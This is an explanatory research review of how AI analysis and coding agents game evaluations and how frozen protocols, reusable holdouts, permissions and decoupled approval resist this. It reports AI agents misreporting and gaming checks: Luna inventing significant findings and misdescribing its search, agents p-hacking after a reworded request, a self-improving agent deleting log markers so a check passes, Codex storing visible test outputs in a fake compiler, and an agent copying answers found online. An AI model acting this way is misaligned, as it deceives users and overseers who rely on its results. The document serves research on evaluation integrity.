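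The most revealing case is the think-tank one, in which Luna ran the same regression on six attitudes to welfare. All six estimates were negative. Luna led with the one on unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate", even though the finding went against the position of its pro-immigration client. When the researchers repeated the run 20 times, Luna led with the same analysis in 13. With an anti-immigration client, it did so in 11 of 20. An agent can favour one side of a question or favour any result that looks strong. At least on these data, Luna did only the second, since its choice depended on the p-value and hardly at all on the client's politics.

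Luna described its search in this case as a "breadth check" that hadn't driven its decisions. The reruns suggest that the search did drive them, so an agent's account of how it chose a method is poor evidence of how it chose.

In the fast-food data, agents could measure employment in several ways, such as counting employees or converting part-time staff into full-time equivalents. They picked each of the main measures at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result available as when it did not. Yet two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of these analyses to be sound.

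On the same task, by contrast, Sonnet 5.5's choice of analysis didn't depend measurably on the p-value, and the model told the user that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It sometimes recognised the data as coming from a famous 1994 paper, but disguising the data made little difference to its behaviour. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, which suggests that good behaviour on one task is a weak guide to behaviour on another.

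### Why another study found only small shifts

An earlier study had milder results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. According to Miao and colleagues, the results shifted only modestly under standard framing or directional framing, in which the user hints at the hoped-for answer.

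According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused an outright request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both agreed when the researchers instead asked them for an "upper-bound" estimate, to be found by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. The agents then wrote loops that ran through the possible analyses and ranked them by significance.

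These findings are more consistent with the others than they first appear. Like the reworded request, the request for a compelling finding in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations rewards a strong result without sounding like cheating. A hint about the hoped-for answer applies much less pressure than either request.

Bias also depends on how many models an agent tries. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposite beliefs had nearly the same results after one round of ten models and diverged only in later rounds. A study with short, ordinary sessions could therefore find almost no bias in an agent that would appear heavily biased over ten rounds.

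Researchers who compare only estimates can also miss a flattering choice of method. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex were told to search among defensible approaches for the result closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis flipped. In one run it relaxed the usual significance threshold to make use of a p-value of 0.10. Codex changed less, but its use of a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant rose from 1 of 20 ordinary runs to 5 of 20 runs under the new instruction. With two independent tests, that rule nearly doubles the false positive rate without changing the estimates.

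The inference method includes the rule for drawing a conclusion from the results, just as it includes the regression. That rule may also be the easiest part to change to get a flattering conclusion, because changing it takes one sentence in the report and no new code.

Pressure also seems to do the most damage when there is no finding to report. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether the same two agents could reproduce published results, with and without a prompt that nudged them towards confirming the finding. The nudge didn't lower overall accuracy, and Codex's rose from 62% to 74%. But on tasks where data or code were missing and the correct response was to say so, the nudge cut Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Agents faced a similar situation in the simulated trials with no effects, where only a false finding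 could satisfy the request.

### Refusals depend on how bad the request sounds

Some models refuse improper requests, but not reliably. *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* (Kawahara and Iwase, 2026), a Japanese study of how far AI systems refuse to take part in research misconduct, tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. When asked to remove outliers after seeing the results, Claude refused every time, ChatGPT complied 30% of the time, and Gemini complied more than 80% of the time. All three complied in more than 75% of attempts when the request involved deciding when to stop collecting data based on how the results looked.

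The second request is no safer than the first, though the first sounds like fraud and the second like ordinary lab practice. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills* reports simulations in which stopping when the result looks good raises the false positive rate from 5% to 19%, and selectively removing outliers raises it to 13%, though the exact figures depend on the details of each simulation. Still, the models' refusals seem to track how bad a practice sounds more closely than how much it distorts the result.

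Kawahara and Iwase also point out that refusal is a matter of chance, so a user can ask again. If a system complies 30% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 66% chance that it will comply at least once in three attempts.

### Choosing the model that labels the data

Biased selection can start before anyone runs a statistical test. Social scientists now often have a language model label thousands of texts, for instance as hostile or friendly to immigrants, and then run their tests on the labels. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions are therefore part of the inference method.

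Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices matter. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested more than 2,000 hypotheses on the resulting labels. About one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion even with the best models, and about half did with small models. A few models and a handful of reworded prompts were enough to make almost anything look significant.

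Most of those errors are accidents. The study shows how much room there is for biased selection but doesn't test whether AI agents take advantage of it. Still, an agent that sets up its own labelling has all of these options, and a reviewer who checks only the final regression would not see which ones it tried.

### Reasoning towards a trained preference

In all the experiments on data analysis, the pressure came from the user's instructions. A system could also acquire a preference in training and then choose methods that serve it. Howe and Carroll (2025) provide the closest evidence in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They gave a small language model certain preferences in simple settings through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. They then gave it instructions that conflicted with those preferences and read the reasoning it wrote before answering.

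The model often followed its training, reinterpreting the instructions until they seemed to allow the answer it had learned to prefer. It gave plausible justifications and paid little attention to possible harm. The task involved no dataset or statistical test, but the model misinterpreted a rule much as an analyst might persuade himself that his protocol permits one more exclusion.

A system that reinterprets its instructions can follow a rule such as "report the planned test" in name only, which is a problem for any attempt to control an AI analyst with written instructions. Models used for oversight may also miss this kind of reasoning. Howe and Carroll found that most of the strongest models could spot it, but smaller ones missed some of it and were occasionally persuaded by it.

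The result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and another AI model graded its reasoning. The grader may have labelled confused readings of the instructions, which small models often produce, as motivated reasoning. The written reasoning may also follow the choice rather than cause it. And a model that distorts an instruction in a simple setting won't necessarily choose a biased regression when it analyzes real data.

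A more direct experiment would train an agent with rewards for significant findings, then give it null data with a neutral request. If it still reported effects, the preference would come from its training rather than the request. None of the studies above did this. Luna's 97 false findings in 99 trials could come from training that rewarded impressive answers or from the model doing what its user asked, and the experiment can't separate the two. The distinction matters because changing the prompt would fix only the second problem.

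## Does fixing the evaluation protocol in advance stop it?

On fresh data, GPT-6-Luna's code gave false positives only at the normal rate, because Luna had chosen its analysis before those data existed. Designers can get the same benefit by fixing the evaluation protocol before the system sees any results, and then denying the system access to it.

Fixing the evaluation protocol in advance works well against a system that picks its method after seeing each method's result. It works less well when the system uses the same test many times, and it doesn't help if somebody chose the protocol because it tends to give the answer they want.

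### How to freeze a protocol

For a research agent, the designers fix the data split, metric, stopping rule and scoring code before the search starts. This includes how the system picks its final answer when time runs out and how the code handles missing or malformed answers.

An agent that controls any of these can improve its score without improving its work. If it controls only the stopping rule, for example, it can stop after a lucky run.

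Someone other than the agent then has to control the protocol. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested research agents built on Claude Opus and kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace. The agents could use those examples only by submitting a model to a program that returned a score. Nobody needs to check whether such an agent follows the protocol, because it can't depart from it without breaking into the scoring program. A written instruction would be weaker, since Howe and Carroll's model reinterpreted instructions that conflicted with its learned preferences.

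Nobody can stop an analyst who already has all the data from changing the evaluation protocol. The usual substitute is preregistration, which Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. A registry stores the dated plan so that readers can compare it with the published analysis, but this catches a departure only if someone makes the comparison. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing biased selection, although careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

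### AIRA2 with and without a frozen protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how much AIRA2 gains from the frozen protocol described earlier, which they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It uses a single 80/10/10 data split, hidden labels and outside scoring. For comparison, they ran a version in which the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, as agents in earlier systems did.

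They measured success by percentile rank, which is the place a submission would have taken on the contest's leaderboard, with 100 for first and 0 for last. These are the averages over 30 contests:

| Running time | With the protocol | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours. It cites a graph for these figures and doesn't explain why they differ from the results table, which is the source of the scores above. The table is the safer source because it lists both scores with their margins of error. The discrepancy matters little, since each gain has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent.

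The protocol seems to have helped mainly by preventing bad submissions. At 24 hours, AIRA2 won gold medals in 32.2% of runs with the protocol and 30.7% without it, a difference of only 1.5 points, compared with a 15-point gap in average rank. AIRA2 made these gains despite giving up a fifth of its labelled data, since it never retrained its final model on the full set.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from freezing alone. The protocol also hid the labels and moved the scoring outside the agents, and the comparison version dropped all of these features together.

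### Why earlier agents stopped improving

Earlier work on similar agents found that their real performance declined when they ran for longer. The researchers blamed overfitting, in which a solution fits the quirks of the data used to choose it and so does worse on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by removing their protocol. Performance peaked early and then slipped, though the drop from 56.8 at 24 hours to 56.3 at 72 hours is well within the margin of error.

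They argue that the cause was inconsistent scoring. If agents choose their own splits, some candidates get an easy split and score well by luck. The search keeps those candidates and builds on them, so it selects for scoring methods that inflate results as well as for good models, even if no agent is trying to cheat.

A shared test removes some of this luck. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate, and on 10% of examples one is right and the other is wrong. If both take the same test of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. If they take different tests of that size, the standard deviation is 1.8 points. Hard examples on a shared test tend to lower both scores, so their effect on the difference mostly cancels out.

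Bugs can distort scores more than luck can. In one contest, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's code stored the outcomes as names but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that ranks solutions by this score will never replace this one as its best candidate.

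Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether AIRA2 was overfitting under the frozen protocol. If it had been overfitting to the 10% slice that guides the search, submissions chosen by their score on that slice should have become worse over time. Instead, they kept improving, and choosing by score on the unseen 10% was only marginally better.

This is surprising, because the standard advice is to hold back unseen data for the final choice. Once every candidate was scored on the same hidden test, holding back that extra data helped little. The finding covers runs of up to 72 hours, and the researchers warn that overfitting could still become a problem when agents get more computing power.

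A frozen protocol also doesn't reveal how a solution got its answers. The same team ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they audited the code by hand, they found that only six of the 11 were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had found the original dataset online, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. Its score was a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. On another task, it trained on a public file that contained the test examples. The split, metric and scoring code had all stayed fixed, but the answers were available elsewhere.

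### Preregistering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration works because the researcher commits to a plan before the data exist. An AI analyst can often get around this safeguard by trying hundreds of analyses of an existing dataset in an afternoon, then choosing which one to register based on their results.

The same problem arises when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument or experimental subject. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. She varied the model, instructions, question and treatment of outliers, among other things, to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present their agreement as evidence that the finding is robust.

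In Vaccaro's template for preregistering such experiments, researchers are asked to state the exact model version, the full prompts, and the rules for retries and unusable answers. They are also asked how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Testing 15 prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected result. This disclosure relies on the researcher's honesty, since private trials leave no public record.

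To get around this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher develop the procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result. Nobody outside the company that makes the model can tune a prompt to it before its release. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient one.

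The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was the right answer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 versions of the procedure on 20 models from four companies. They counted a version as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

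| Task | Hacked results | Failed to recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The researchers also preregistered their own test, in which six of the seven versions that had hacked the latest model at the time failed on the next one. In the wider data, at least 60% of hacks still failed when the researchers imitated someone strategically choosing the version most likely to work. The figure was at least 50% when they analyzed each company's models separately, though some of those samples were small. When they added a real effect to the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model did.

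The 53% threshold is loose, however. A result would have to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 44 did. In the full results that Thomas and colleagues list for the food diaries, 24% of all valid results reached 53%. Versions that reached it on one model reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, so picking a version by its result gave almost no advantage on the next model. The protocol is supposed to achieve this. On the peer reviews, picking by result still gave some advantage: 12% of all results reached the threshold, but versions that reached it on one model did so again on the next model 26% of the time.

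The delay is short. For someone registering on a random day during the study, the median wait for the next model would have been 10.3 days. A researcher could still register several plans and publish only the one that worked.

This protocol protects only studies in which the model's answers are the data. If an agent runs regressions on an old survey, switching to a new model doesn't provide new data. The equivalent protection for such a study is to register the analysis before the next wave of the survey comes out, which may be years away.

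### How a fixed test wears out

When new data are scarce, people reuse the same test. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a system can use that information to raise its score without learning anything about the world.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no machine learning. A contestant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, and about half of them do slightly better than chance on the hidden labels. The contestant keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on each question. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote should score about 61% on those labels but only 50% on new questions. The inflation in the score grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels.

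Ordinary analysis can do similar damage by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, all random noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new ones. The analyst had used the held-out examples to choose variables, so they no longer gave an independent check.

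### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult held-out data many times. It stands between the analyst and the data and works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average, such as how often a classifier is right.
2. Thresholdout calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out exactly where the line is.
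4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, and takes one off a budget, B.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose ideas hold up learns only that the training figures were about right, which reveals very little about the held-out data. The analyst learns more only after overfitting, and the budget limits how often that can happen. The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a dataset without revealing much about any one record.

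Suppose the analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout achieves this, for as long as fewer than B questions overfit, if the number of held-out examples is at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask a huge number. The budget has a much stronger effect, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes as a limitation because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out examples.

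The constants are also large. With 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and answers accurate to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time, the proof requires about 70 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, with a threshold of 4 points, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% score. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables carried a real signal. So the method can work far outside the range the proof covers, but users then have to rely on experiments rather than a guarantee.

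### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, is simpler and designed for contests. It keeps a record of each contestant's lowest error so far and measures each new submission's error on the hidden labels. If the new error is lower than the record by more than a fixed step, η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

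This defeats the random-guess attack because most random lists don't beat the record, so the contestant learns almost nothing from them. The error starts at no more than 1 and each improvement lowers it by at least about η, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, which limits how much the contestant can learn no matter how many submissions they make.

With a suitable step size, the Ladder's published record stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error among the submissions, with high probability, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test labels. With 4,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 makes √(k/n) ten times larger but raises the Ladder's bound by only 9%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below the order of √(log(k)/n), so some loss of accuracy from reusing the test is unavoidable.

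Choosing η in advance is awkward, so another version of the method sets the step size from the data. It reports an improvement only if the error falls below the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. This suggests that the version has few side effects, but we learn little about how well it prevents overfitting, because that contest had hardly any.

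The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. It is easy to run a hundred copies of an AI agent, so the Ladder would have to treat all the copies as a single contestant.

Bertran and colleagues tried an even stricter Ladder, in which the agent learns only whether its latest model beat the record. Suppose an agent can make 50 attempts and the run ends after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. That is few enough that 5,000 validation examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the final score is within 4.7 percentage points of its true value.

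Across eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, agents restricted to yes-or-no feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. The researchers think this is because good machine learning strategies are short lists of familiar choices. They compressed an agent's strategy into a note of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short to hold much about the quirks of a particular test. A new agent given the note could largely match the original's performance, though it had never seen the validation data.

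Those agents had a neutral prompt that told them to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. The researchers also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, these agents scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. That gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short note, so the compression test can also detect exploitation of the validation data. It caught every checkpoint that did this and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

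### An agent that used up its test

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a coding agent overfitted almost completely. The paper studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing them is expensive, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. They asked the coding agent to find a way to choose 32 of the 107 tasks and estimate the full score from them.

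The coding agent had the results of six models and a fixed evaluation protocol, cross-validation that left out one model at a time. The researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden throughout. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

So the agent had nearly eliminated its validation error without getting better at the task. The protocol had not changed, and only the hidden model revealed the problem.

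AIRA2 searched for 72 hours without overfitting noticeably. The number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference. By the researchers' speed estimates, AIRA2 could try between 8 and 160 candidates a day on slow tasks, so it may well have made more than 34 attempts in three days.

The size of the test matters more. When k equally good candidates are scored on a test with n examples, luck inflates the best score by an amount roughly proportional to √(log(k)/n). The inflation therefore grows slowly as candidates are added but quickly as the test shrinks. The task-selection data contain 642 results, from six models on 107 tasks, but only six examples for predicting a new model's score, because each model counts as one example. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples on each of their tasks. By this formula, the inflation is about 29 times larger with six examples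 than with 5,000.

The count of 34 attempts also understates how much searching the agent did. There are roughly 10^27 ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and a single candidate method can search through many of them. The agent could see the six models' results while designing its methods, whereas AIRA2's agents never saw the labels in their test. A Ladder that reported only improvements wouldn't have helped much, because the agent could have calculated the validation error itself.

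Before relying on a frozen test, designers need to ask how many independent examples it contains, how many times the system will query it, and how much each result reveals about the test. AIRA2's hidden slices did well on all three counts in three-day runs. A test with six examples will stop being a reliable measure almost immediately if the agent can see them.

### A protocol that leans from the start

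All these safeguards protect against choosing an inference method based on the result it gives. They don't stop someone from committing in advance to a method that they know will favor one conclusion. The seed merchant who registers the sign test before planting does this while following every rule of preregistration.

The food diaries contain a possible example. One version of the procedure used a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples for the model to imitate. This version picked the second day at least 53% of the time on 8 of the 17 models that gave usable answers, about twice the rate for all versions together. With only 17 models, this could be luck. But if the worked examples do make models more likely to pick the second day, a researcher who noticed could register that prompt for the next model and have a good chance of getting the same false result.

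A larger test set wouldn't fix a biased protocol. It reduces random error, so the protocol would give its wrong answer more consistently. If AIRA2's scoring code had contained a bug, every candidate would have been scored with the same bug, and 72 hours of search would have produced the solution that exploited it best. The designers could fix the bug once they found it, but scores from before and after the fix would not be comparable.

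Running the frozen protocol on null data before using it would catch some of these problems. If a prompt finds fewer calories on the second day in diaries where the two days don't differ, it is biased. The merchant's sign test is harder to catch, because it works properly on null data in which crossed and self-fertilised plants are equally likely to be taller. A reviewer could expose it only by building null data with the lopsided height differences that the merchant relies on.

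## Does separating the selector from the scorer stop it?

Someone or something still has to apply a frozen protocol. If the system that chooses the methods also does the scoring, or can influence whatever does, it can raise its score while the written rules stay the same. AIRA2 runs its scoring program in a separate container. Other designs separate the selector from the scorer far less, and some separate them more.

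Separating the selector from the scorer works well against a system that would otherwise change its own score, but less well against one that finds work that scores highly for the wrong reasons. The table below lists the main arrangements, from weakest to strongest separation.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The same model does the work and scores it | Some careless mistakes | One set of preferences shapes both the work and the score |
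| The system can't reach the scoring code | Editing the scorer | Falsifying what the scorer reads, or fitting the work to visible tests |
| The system can't see the answers or official scores | Copying answers and tuning to the official score | Failing in ways that the hidden tests don't cover |
| A different model does the scoring | A model grading its own work | Errors that both models share, and persuasion |
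| A different party holds the criteria | Redefining success | Exploiting gaps in the criteria, or a scorer with its own stake |
| Measurements of the outside world decide | Winning by argument alone | Doing well only where someone measures |

Designers can combine these arrangements, and most of the systems below use several.

### A model that marks its own work

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of AI agents that improve code step by step. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and could see a proxy score but not a more realistic one.

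In 43 of the tasks, they tried to speed up GPU kernels, which are programs that each run one operation on a graphics chip. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was how fast a whole AI model trained with the new kernel. In another ten tasks, they wrote algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

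In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't. Some of those kernels may have been legitimate speedups. If an operation takes up little of the training time, speeding it up will barely change the total, and the researchers counted every kernel that produced no gain in training speed. But the problem grew as the search went on. The share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

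The researchers then had each model review its own work during the search. The model looked back over its code changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it thought so, the warning went into its later prompts. The table shows how often the visible score improved without a real gain:

| When the model reviewed itself | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
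| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so that dip may be chance. Reviewing each new best score helped most on kernels and did the most harm on algorithms. Self-review also left the incentive in place, because the search still kept whatever had the highest visible score.

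### Putting the scoring code out of reach

A system that can edit its own scorer can raise its score without doing better work. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, but it can't change the outer program that keeps an archive of past versions and picks which ones to develop.

The developers nevertheless found a version that cheated. They had asked the system to fix a fault in which the agent claimed to have used tools that it hadn't used, and they checked for this fault using special markers in the agent's log. The version removed the code that wrote the markers, so the check found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score, though the fault remained. The agent couldn't change the selector, but it could still change the log that the scorer used.

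*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the public records of four self-improving systems and one automated research system for this kind of problem. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model. The researchers counted a change as tampering if it broke a basic condition of honest evaluation, such as the requirement that a stored score match the score actually achieved.

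To find an auditor, they planted pairs of edits in recorded code changes. In each pair, one edit broke such a condition and the other was a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which caught 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

Luna reported tampering in all five systems. The share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, and was 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes from the first ten iterations remained in the final best agent 80 to 100 iterations later. Those final agents had 3.5 and 5.2 findings on average.

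False alarms probably inflate these rates. If a code change contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, it would flag at least one 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, though, so Luna may flag ordinary edits less often. The audit also doesn't measure how much each change raised the agent's score. A selector could keep a false record for 80 iterations because the record helped the agent win, or because nothing in the system removed it.

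*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that uses permissions to limit what agents can do. When an agent starts, the harness gives it a token for each thing it may do, such as changing files in one folder or contacting one website. Every operation that affects the outside world needs the right token, and an agent can't make tokens or grant itself new permissions. It can write new tools, but those tools can use only the tokens it already has.

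L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and its designers have proved that many of these checks work. A change that breaks a proved property won't build, but the designers point out that an agent improving L3M itself could weaken the statement of the property and pass by proving something easier. Their answer is to have someone other than the agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under separate permissions.

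The proofs cover individual checks rather than whole sessions, and don't show that the agent used its permissions well. An agent restricted in this way could still run twenty regressions and report the best one, since all of them use data it is allowed to read.

Restricting an agent's permissions can also make it less useful. On 37 programming tasks with three attempts each, Claude Opus 5 in L3M succeeded in 41.7% of attempts when it could run shell commands, which control the computer directly, and 27.0% when it couldn't. The same model reached 59.5% in Claude Code with no permission checks, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute some of that gap to L3M being new and untuned. Designers can protect a scorer without losing this much performance by running it on another machine and leaving the agent's tools unchanged.

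### Decoupled approval

Designers can't always put the scorer out of the agent's reach. An agent that works with a human scorer, for example, can flatter or mislead that person. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train an agent so that it has no incentive to influence the scorer.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its score. Its supervisor would honestly score working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering also adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that moment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a score for the action it has just taken. Working earns 1 and tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

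In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The score then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about. Here are the scores if the agent picks each action half the time:

| Action it carries out | Score if it asks about working | Score if it asks about tampering |
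|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Tampering still raises the scores, but it raises both by the same amount. If the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so working leads by its true advantage of 1 whatever p is. Training therefore pushes the agent towards working.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest score for action k, π(k) the probability that the agent picks k, and c the amount that tampering adds. A common training method, the policy gradient, changes the agent's settings in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent picks k independently of the action that affects c, the average change is:

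E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once. The average change is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

This assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose instead that the agent persuades its supervisor to approve of tampering, so that the extra 10 appears only when the agent asks about tampering. Working then averages 1 and tampering averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Once p exceeds 10%, training will make the agent tamper even more. Decoupled approval therefore protects against an agent that inflates all its scores, but may fail against one that changes what its supervisor values.

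The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects in advance, because the agent aims only for immediate approval.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval in place of people.

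| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the same level, but most of the fall from 78% came with the switch to immediate approval, which gives an agent no reason to create future opportunities to tamper. Tampering fell to 18% with that switch, and decoupling reduced it to 6%. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

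The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but it failed on one that was. This agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

An AI data analyst could in principle learn the same way, with a supervisor scoring a proposed method other than the one the agent had just run. A report that made the supervisor score every method more generously would then give no advantage to the method that produced it. But if the supervisor sincerely approves of the seed merchant's sign test, decoupled approval will teach the agent to use it.

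### Hiding the tests

Even when a system can't change the scorer, it can fit its work to the tests it sees. SpecBench's main experiments gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to a complete operating system. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined those features as a real user would.

Nearly all the agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests. On one task, they had to write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

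Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The selector discarded it in favour of the table, which scored higher on the visible tests. The selector and the scorer both worked as designed, and nobody had edited either.

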